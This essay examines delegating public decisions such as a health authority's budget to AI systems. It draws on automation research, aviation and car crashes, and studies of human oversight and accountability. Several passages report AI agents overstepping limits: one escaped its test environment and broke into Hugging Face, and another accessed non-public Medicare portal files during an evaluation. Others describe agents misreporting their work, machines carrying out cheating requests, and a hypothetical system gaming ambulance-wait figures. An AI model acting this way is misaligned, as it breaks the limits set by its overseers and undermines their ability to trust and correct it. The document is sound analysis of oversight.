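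There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to the board. The AI systems were told to persuade, whereas a budgeting system should be told to inform. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a board would use its system every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make such effects last.

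Purposes can also stop being people's own if the system doesn't keep to them. A purpose includes limits on what may be sacrificed for it, and a system that exceeds its authority may break those limits. The pilot analogy assumes that the pilot flies to the destination on the ticket. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face is a reason not to assume the same of AI systems.

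In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Participants wanted to delegate the whole task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. They were most eager to delegate travel and communication, and most reluctant to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none".

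Wheeler and colleagues describe the typical preference as "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but people keep authority over the decisions that matter. One participant wanted an AI to act on its own but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". This is close to what the pilot analogy recommends. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The other participants may have taken this right for granted or not cared about it. The tasks were hypothetical, and most participants knew a fair amount about AI.

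People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers controlled for trust in the AI. For some activities, then, doing the work is part of the purpose. Someone who wants to climb a mountain would not be satisfied with a helicopter ride to the top, however capable the system flying it. This gives people a good reason to keep some decisions about their own lives, which Raz's exception for matters people should decide for themselves would allow. It gives the board a weaker reason to keep its decisions, because whether board members find budgeting fulfilling matters little to a patient waiting for an ambulance.

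## Can people supervise a system that outperforms them?

Even if the health authority's board agrees on its values, someone still has to notice when the system's forecasts are wrong, and that person will usually forecast less accurately than the system. Airline crews have had a similar job for decades. An autopilot can hold altitude and heading for hours, more steadily than a person can, but the pilots have to watch it and take over if it fails.

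### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about people running industrial plants, explained why supervising an automated system is harder than it sounds. She noticed that designers often automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, and then leave those operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over in an emergency.

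An operator who has only watched a process is out of practice at controlling it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. Bainbridge thought that a formerly experienced operator might overshoot in the same way after watching for a long time. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

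Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. The health authority could have the same problem. Planners who drew up budgets by hand for twenty years may spot a strange allocation straight away, but when they retire, their successors will have read only the system's summaries.

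Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Some would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds can't do that.

Even watching the system is difficult. Vigilance experiments showed that highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. They can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

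Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company automated because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why his judgement should win when he and the computer disagree.

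Bainbridge's remedies cost money or reduce performance. Operators can run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers can make a system fail obviously, so that automatic compensation doesn't hide a fault until nobody can control it. They can also make the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow when making decisions, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the most spending on training.

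### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the ocean floor almost two years later. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in its 2012 final report.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in slight turbulence. The captain had recently gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots, aged 37 and 32, in the cockpit. The younger one was at the controls, though he had less than half the other's flying hours.

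At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic control of engine thrust soon followed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers were getting speeds that didn't agree. They also switched the flight controls to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.)

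The crew had to work out from the displays what had happened. The speed on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and a stall warning had sounded briefly twice. No message clearly indicated that the computers had found conflicting airspeeds. Even so, the older co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

By then the younger pilot had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. His colleague asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The younger one applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, when he needed to push it down. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which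 it could fly normally.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was soon falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and the co-pilots told him they had lost control. The recordings stop 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, at 2:14:28.

The original fault was minor. The engines worked, the aircraft responded to the controls, and according to the BEA the icing made the speed displays wrong for about a minute at most. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot called for it. Both had practised it in a simulator, but neither had trained at high altitude in the procedure or in flying by hand.

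The BEA suggests several reasons why the younger pilot may have disbelieved the stall warning. The earlier warnings had stopped by themselves. He may have taken the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, had reappeared and was indicating that he should raise the nose. He may also have shared a common belief that this kind of aircraft couldn't stall, overlooking the loss of its automatic protection.

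Later the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall and the pilot was making it worse. When he began to correct the stall by lowering the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned.

The accident closely fits Bainbridge's account of taking over. But the crew didn't have to detect a mistake by the autopilot, because a warning alerted them when it disconnected. A forecasting system that has gone wrong will usually still produce a budget. The health authority's board has a week to respond, while the pilots had less than a minute, but the board may get no sign that anything is wrong.

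The BEA investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, as its case page, *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, explains, so the question of guilt went to the courts. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter because it found mistakes by both companies but no certain link between those mistakes and the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court reversed the acquittals, held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the pilots "went as far as their abilities allowed".

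According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, the court found that Airbus knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents by the day of the crash, but underestimated the danger and didn't inform airlines properly. It also found that Air France had given its pilots no relevant training for the combination of failures they met. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand.

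Reuters contrasts the court's wide view of the causes with the BEA's focus on the pilots, but the two agree on what matters for supervision. The BEA concluded that the safety model had relied on crews to stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the fault quickly, and that training didn't reliably prepare pilots for this. Regulators later changed the rules on airspeed sensors and the way pilots train, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

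### Pilots who believed the computer

Simulator experiments give some idea of how often people fail as supervisors, which a single crash can't. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). At several points the automation failed without an alert, for example by not carrying out an instruction the pilot had entered. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, though the information needed to catch them was on their displays. They also received a false message that an engine was on fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. They shut the engine down anyway, and about two thirds later remembered seeing other signs of fire that hadn't been there.

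In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flying task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention, and it was usually but not always correct. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the computer gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed it about 65% of the time. Students are not pilots, but lack of skill can't easily explain the gap between the groups, because both had the same instruments and training.

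*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for people who supervise AI systems, because most of their work is also keeping track of a situation, deciding what to do, and recognising failures.

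A system can make people worse at the part of the job they still do and save many lives overall, so these problems don't mean that airlines should remove the autopilot. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, about a 39-fold drop. Automation clearly helped, by flying precisely when crews are tired and warning them when they are about to hit a mountain, but better engines, weather radar, training and accident investigation also contributed.

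### Doctors after the AI is switched off

A colonoscopy lets a doctor look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when experienced doctors who are used to this help work without it.

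Researchers studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it for some patients but not others. In the three months before, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI. The fall of six percentage points matters because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

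The study was observational, so the drop may have other causes, such as differences between the earlier patients and those who later had colonoscopies without AI. Lost skill also can't easily explain why doctors using the AI fell below the original rate, finding adenomas in about 25% of patients. Three months seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the skill. They may mainly have lost the habit of searching, which might come back quickly. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that AI makes doctors permanently worse.

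The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, generalises the worry. It describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system, and raises the question of when she will stop noticing that a clause is missing. According to the article, a rule such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. The article recommends regular practice without the system. For the authority's planners, that would mean drawing up part of a budget by hand every year.

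### Do people and AI do better together?

If people add something to a better system, the two together should beat the system alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but roughly a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

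The average includes both gains and losses. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to do harm when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

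Nearly all of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, and most tested one person giving a quick answer with an AI suggestion on the screen. Later studies have tried better ways for people and AI to work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had doctors and an AI system diagnose cases separately, after which the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. With the AI, they scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%. Although the difference from the doctors' scores wasn't statistically significant, the study gives no evidence that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

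The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening is more encouraging for keeping humans involved. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, which included more than 100,000 women, an AI system sent the mammograms it rated low-risk to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. In results from 2025, this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual method, with 44% less reading. The final results, published in early 2026, showed that women in the AI group were no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings. The number of such cancers is a sign of how many the screening missed.

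The radiologists in MASAI were experts about as capable as the AI, and its output guided where they spent their time, rather than leaving them as a last check on a superior machine. The authority's planners might be in that position now, but if the system keeps improving, they will be more like the people judging hotel reviews.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations a year about where to station ambulances, and 20 of them are wrong. An official reviews them all. She catches half of the wrong ones, a good result for someone who forecasts less well than the system. But she also overturns 3% of the 980 that were right, because some good recommendations look odd. She removes ten errors and adds about 29, so the total rises from 20 to about 39.

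Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that she overturns. If every error is equally serious, and she puts a correct decision in place of each error she catches, review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In this case, *f* has to be below 10 ÷ 980, or about 1%. The same official could have been very useful a few years earlier, when the system was worse:

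| Wrong out of 1,000 before review | Wrong after review, if she catches half and overturns 3% of the right ones | Review helps only if she overturns fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 124 | 12.5% of the right ones |
| 50 | about 54 | 2.6% |
| 20 | about 39 | 1.0% |
| 2 | about 31 | 0.1% |

The supervisor is as good at her job as before, but the system now makes fewer errors for her to catch and more correct recommendations for her to overturn by mistake. If she overturned a recommendation only when she was very sure, she would make fewer of these mistakes, but she would also catch fewer errors.

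The calculation depends on treating all errors alike. If one of the ten errors she catches would have left a town with no ambulance for a month, and the 29 she adds only place ambulances a few streets from the best spot, the review is well worth having. So it makes sense to concentrate the review on the recommendations that could do the most damage.

The number of errors also depends on what happens when the official objects. Suppose her objection sends the recommendation to a team that spends a day on it, instead of overturning it. The team would get about 39 cases, ten of them wrong. If it correctly judged nine in ten of the wrong recommendations and nine in ten of the right ones, it would fix nine errors and add about three, reducing the total from 20 to about 14. The official's judgement hasn't improved, but the authority now uses it to decide what to examine instead of what to do. This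 works only if the team can be right more often than she is.

### When checking is easier than doing

A supervisor who can check a system's answers doesn't need to match it at finding them, and checking is sometimes far easier. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 and 97 do. Such checks are the best answer to Bainbridge's impossible task, because the operator she described had no test to apply and had to judge by whether a decision looked acceptable.

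Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that how people delegate a task should depend partly on how easily the result can be checked. They work at Google DeepMind, and most of their proposals concern AI agents. People can delegate a mathematical proof or a formally verifiable program without trusting whoever produced it, because a computer can check the result. Open-ended research is harder to check, so it needs either a delegate people have good reason to trust or expensive oversight.

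A clerk can check that a health budget adds up and keeps every emergency department open, but not that it will save more lives than the alternatives. The health authority can check more of the budget by asking the system for short-term predictions, such as how many calls each ambulance station will get next month, and comparing them with what happens.

A second system can help where no direct test exists. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 2% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree in about 39 cases out of 1,000, and people can study those carefully. Both will be wrong in less than one case in 1,000. But if they share half of their mistakes, about ten errors in 1,000 cases will go unnoticed because the systems agree.

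Officials can also study a random sample in depth. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and they examine 100, they have about a seven in eight chance of finding at least one error. They will learn roughly how often the system is wrong and are very likely to notice if the rate jumps from 2% to 10%, though they will miss most individual errors. Reviewers need to reach their own view of each case before they see the system's recommendation.

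All of this takes time, which the crew of flight 447 didn't have. The authority can give itself more time by making decisions reversible, for example by trying a new ambulance plan for a month before selling the old stations. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want stricter controls on actions that people can't undo, such as deleting a database or executing a trade.

Some evidence suggests that people learn to check AI's work when checking is easy. In a discussion on the AI newsletter Understanding AI, a writer pointed out that some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without reading them properly, and that the profession learned to check. He expects other fields to learn by similar trial and error. But few mistakes in a health budget are as easy to find as a made-up case, which a judge can look up in a minute. A reader objected that human approval works only as long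 as the AI can't persuade people to approve its plans, and it might persuade them simply by producing very good plans most of the time.

### Approval fatigue

People who can easily check one AI answer may struggle to check hundreds a day. Doctors' computers have long warned them about dangerous combinations of drugs. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Doctors stopped reading them partly because many were pointless. People who receive frequent approval requests from AI agents could also stop reading them and click "yes" out of habit.

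Suppose the health authority uses 50 agents to carry out its budget, and each asks for approval ten times a day. An official who spends one minute on each of the 500 requests will work for more than eight hours without a break. If 2% of the requests are bad, she has to find ten among 490 harmless ones, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention suggests she will probably miss some. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management studies, where it means the number of subordinates one manager can handle. They think organisations need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

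Long chains of agents add another difficulty. The budgeting system might assign one agent to cut overtime, which assigns another to redraw the rotas, which assigns a third to cancel shifts. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may carry out any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unchallenged. If each handover preserves the original intention 98% of the time, and failures are independent, ten handovers preserve it only about 82% of the time. The official may see a reasonable-looking request to cancel one shift on Tuesday and never see that the chain has cancelled every night shift in a village. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question an ambiguous instruction or ask a person to confirm it. This would catch some misunderstandings but also send the official more requests.

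People who use agents already report both kinds of trouble. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and identified 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, including exceeding their authority and misreporting what they have done. One user, as paraphrased in the paper, complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work himself. If that were typical, delegating would be pointless. But people post about bad experiences more than good ones, and the researchers used the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to measure how common they are.

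They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Nobody tested whether users would have missed them, but if the users are right, approving each step will mostly catch the failures that matter least.

Users who had encountered a particular failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who only thought it plausible. This suggests showing supervisors many failures. Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The authority could instead plant serious errors in old budgets and have its officials practise finding them. It would also learn how many correct answers the officials overturn, which it needs to know before letting them overrule the system.

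## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong?

An official who approves 500 requests a day from AI agents will eventually approve a bad one. Suppose that request cancels a village's last remaining night shift, and a patient dies. The log will show the official's name and when she clicked "yes", but probably not that she had a minute to decide or that somebody else chose how many requests she would get.

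Matthias and Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible for harms like this. In practice, people usually do blame somebody, often within days, but it may be whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had very little control over it.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation in a similar way, because people blame the operator for a failure over which he had little real control.

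One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The operators had made the accident much worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

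Some writers on aviation call airline pilots "legal sponges" because pilots take on the legal responsibility for what automation does. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that this rule has not changed for decades, while computers have taken over most of the flying. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as on Air France flight 447, the pilot is the only part that the official categories can class as having malfunctioned. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found a similar focus on human responsibility throughout the history of autopilot and cruise control.

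A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the idea well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had misclassified her, and the automatic brakes Volvo had built into the car were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had apparently been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job, but Uber had given her a long, uneventful watch, which people are known to be bad at.

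### What would count as evidence

An operator who takes the blame may deserve it, so cases like these can't establish the theory by themselves. That would require evidence that operators get more blame than their share of control justifies. Elish chose her accidents to illustrate the idea, and she discusses one that doesn't fit. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. She suggests they did so partly because the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and partly because investigators had already spent months on the case when it became public.

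A good test would compare the early blame with investigators' later findings for every serious accident involving a certain kind of automation. A simpler option is an experiment that keeps the machine's behaviour the same and changes only whether a person was there.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, people mainly blamed that one, human or not. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to step in, people blamed a machine main driver less if its backup was human (an average of 57 on a scale of 0 to 100) than if its backup was another machine (68), even though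 the main driver had done the same thing in both cases.

This supports the claim that having a human present protects the machine's reputation, but the size of the effect is less certain. When both had erred, people in the first two studies gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine, but the gap was under three points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. The participants were also reading about an imaginary crash, which is very different from serving on a jury.

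Elish says she is writing about public blame, not legal liability. The "legal sponge" claim needs evidence about who pays and who goes to prison, and that evidence is more mixed. For example, a French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over flight 447.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built an automated system into the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. The system relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), the company presented the aircraft as an update that wouldn't need much extra pilot training.

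In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the system on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots fought it for several minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 a faulty sensor set off the same system on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots in both crashes had their hands on the controls, but it is harder to say how much control they had. They could have cut the power to the motor that was moving the tail, as a crew on the same Lion Air aircraft had done the day before, with advice from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But the Lion Air pilots who crashed had never heard of the system and had to work out what it was doing during the emergency. The Ethiopian pilots had some warning, because Boeing and the American regulator had sent out instructions after the first crash. They cut the power, found that they couldn't move the tail by hand,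 and switched the power back on, after which the system pushed the nose down again.

Some of the early blame fell on the pilots. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that they hadn't completely followed the procedures, and a few weeks later the congressman Sam Graves told a hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. But two new aircraft had crashed in the same way within five months, and investigators had the flight recorders, so attention soon moved to the design and to what Boeing had told regulators.

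The US Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed to drop the charge if the company paid a settlement and obeyed the law. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken that agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department stopped seeking a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that Boeing instead agreed to a fine of $243.6 million, $455 million for its own safety and compliance programmes, and another $444.5 million for the victims' families, about $1.3 million for each person who died.

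O'Connor dismissed the charge because he thought he had no power to refuse, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". On 31 March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the families' attempt to revive the case. Prosecutors have tried only one individual, former Boeing technical pilot Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. Compensation lawsuits continue, and in August 2026 one family was preparing to ask a third Illinois jury for damages, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*.

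Boeing paid a great deal, and nobody went to prison. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second crash, said that "there wouldn't be meaningful accountability without a trial" (Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). Prosecutors replied that a jury might have acquitted Boeing, which would have left the families with less. That may be true, but people would also have had to explain under oath at a trial why the pilots weren't told. The families' lawyer argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes. He isn't neutral, but if he is right, the people with the most control over these flights were those who decided years earlier what to tell the regulator.

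### Tesla's Autopilot in Florida

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is required to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

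McGee had much more control than the Lion Air pilots. He could have looked up, and his foot was on the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking on its own. People blamed him first, with good reason, and he settled with the victims' side before the trial. But he told the court that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. Tesla had named the feature "Autopilot" and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

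In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it told the appeals court that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side had answered in September that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Three state attorneys general have asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (ifeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

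The verdict counts somewhat against the crumple-zone theory. The driver, McGee, was distracted and admitted his mistake, so the jury could easily have blamed only him. It also held Tesla responsible, but only after six years and a trial that depended on evidence the plaintiffs struggled to get. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from the crash, which an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered from the car's computer. Without that data, McGee might have seemed solely responsible.

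### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI says the agent was looking for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records. The company found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

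Nobody had told the agent to do this. OpenAI exercised control through how it set up the evaluation, what it let the agent access and how closely it monitored the agent. There was no pilot or driver to blame, and the public blamed the company from the start.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary committee. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to appear. Kwon apologised. He mostly had to explain the delay, which was a human decision. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. Staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, he said, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. These are poor reasons, as he conceded, but somebody acted on them. He could give no comparable reason for the break-in,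 which he called accidental.

Kwon also sensibly advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, though the advice would have been better received from someone else.

The committee was a forum in Bovens's sense, though the consequences for OpenAI are less certain. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Emails and texts that came out in November showed delays and worry inside the government as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for legislation in 2027. So far, the main consequences for OpenAI have been embarrassment and the work of reviewing its own records.

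### Cheating by setting a goal

Delegating may also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the simplest task, people saw die rolls and reported the results, earning more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules (such as what to report when the die showed a two), by choosing from honest and biased training data, or by just setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

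In the preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, about 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote rules for a machine to follow, and only 12% to 16% when they set a goal for it. The pattern was the same whether people chose to delegate or had to.

The likely explanation is that a goal lets people ask for cheating without spelling it out. Writing "when you see a two, report a six" is plainly a lie, but moving a dial towards profit feels more like expressing a preference. In a version with written instructions, one participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad" (Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025)).

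Human agents provide some protection here because they sometimes refuse to cheat. Köbis and colleagues found that people writing instructions in ordinary language didn't always request more cheating from machines than from other people, but the machines were far more likely than people to carry out a request for outright cheating. Adding a ban on the specific kind of cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

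This is a problem for the pilot analogy, in which people choose the goal and delegate everything else. A passenger can't do much harm by choosing to fly to Lisbon. But suppose the health authority's board tells its system to get average ambulance waits below 15 minutes, and the system does so by starting the clock later on difficult calls. No board member would have ordered anyone to falsify the records, but they may be pleased with the figures and have little interest in checking them.

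I wouldn't rely too heavily on an experiment with die rolls. The participants were also anonymous and earned small bonuses, while a board has to worry about minutes, auditors and journalists.

The board can also reduce the risk with little effort by adding limits to the purpose it sets. If it writes down that the system may not change how staff record calls, the system has a specific ban to follow, and board members can't later claim the question never came up.

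### How responsible people feel

People who work with automation often feel less in control, which is to be expected when they have less control. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. The more the system did, the less control people reported. An indirect measure of their sense of control changed too. People normally perceive a deliberate act and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and this illusion weakened as automation increased.

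*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) examines decisions closer to those at issue here. Adriana Salatino and colleagues asked military cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Some had advice from an aggressive AI system and some from a cautious one. The advice shifted their decisions in the hard cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either system than with none. But the indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, so their sense of their own part in the decision hadn't simply faded.

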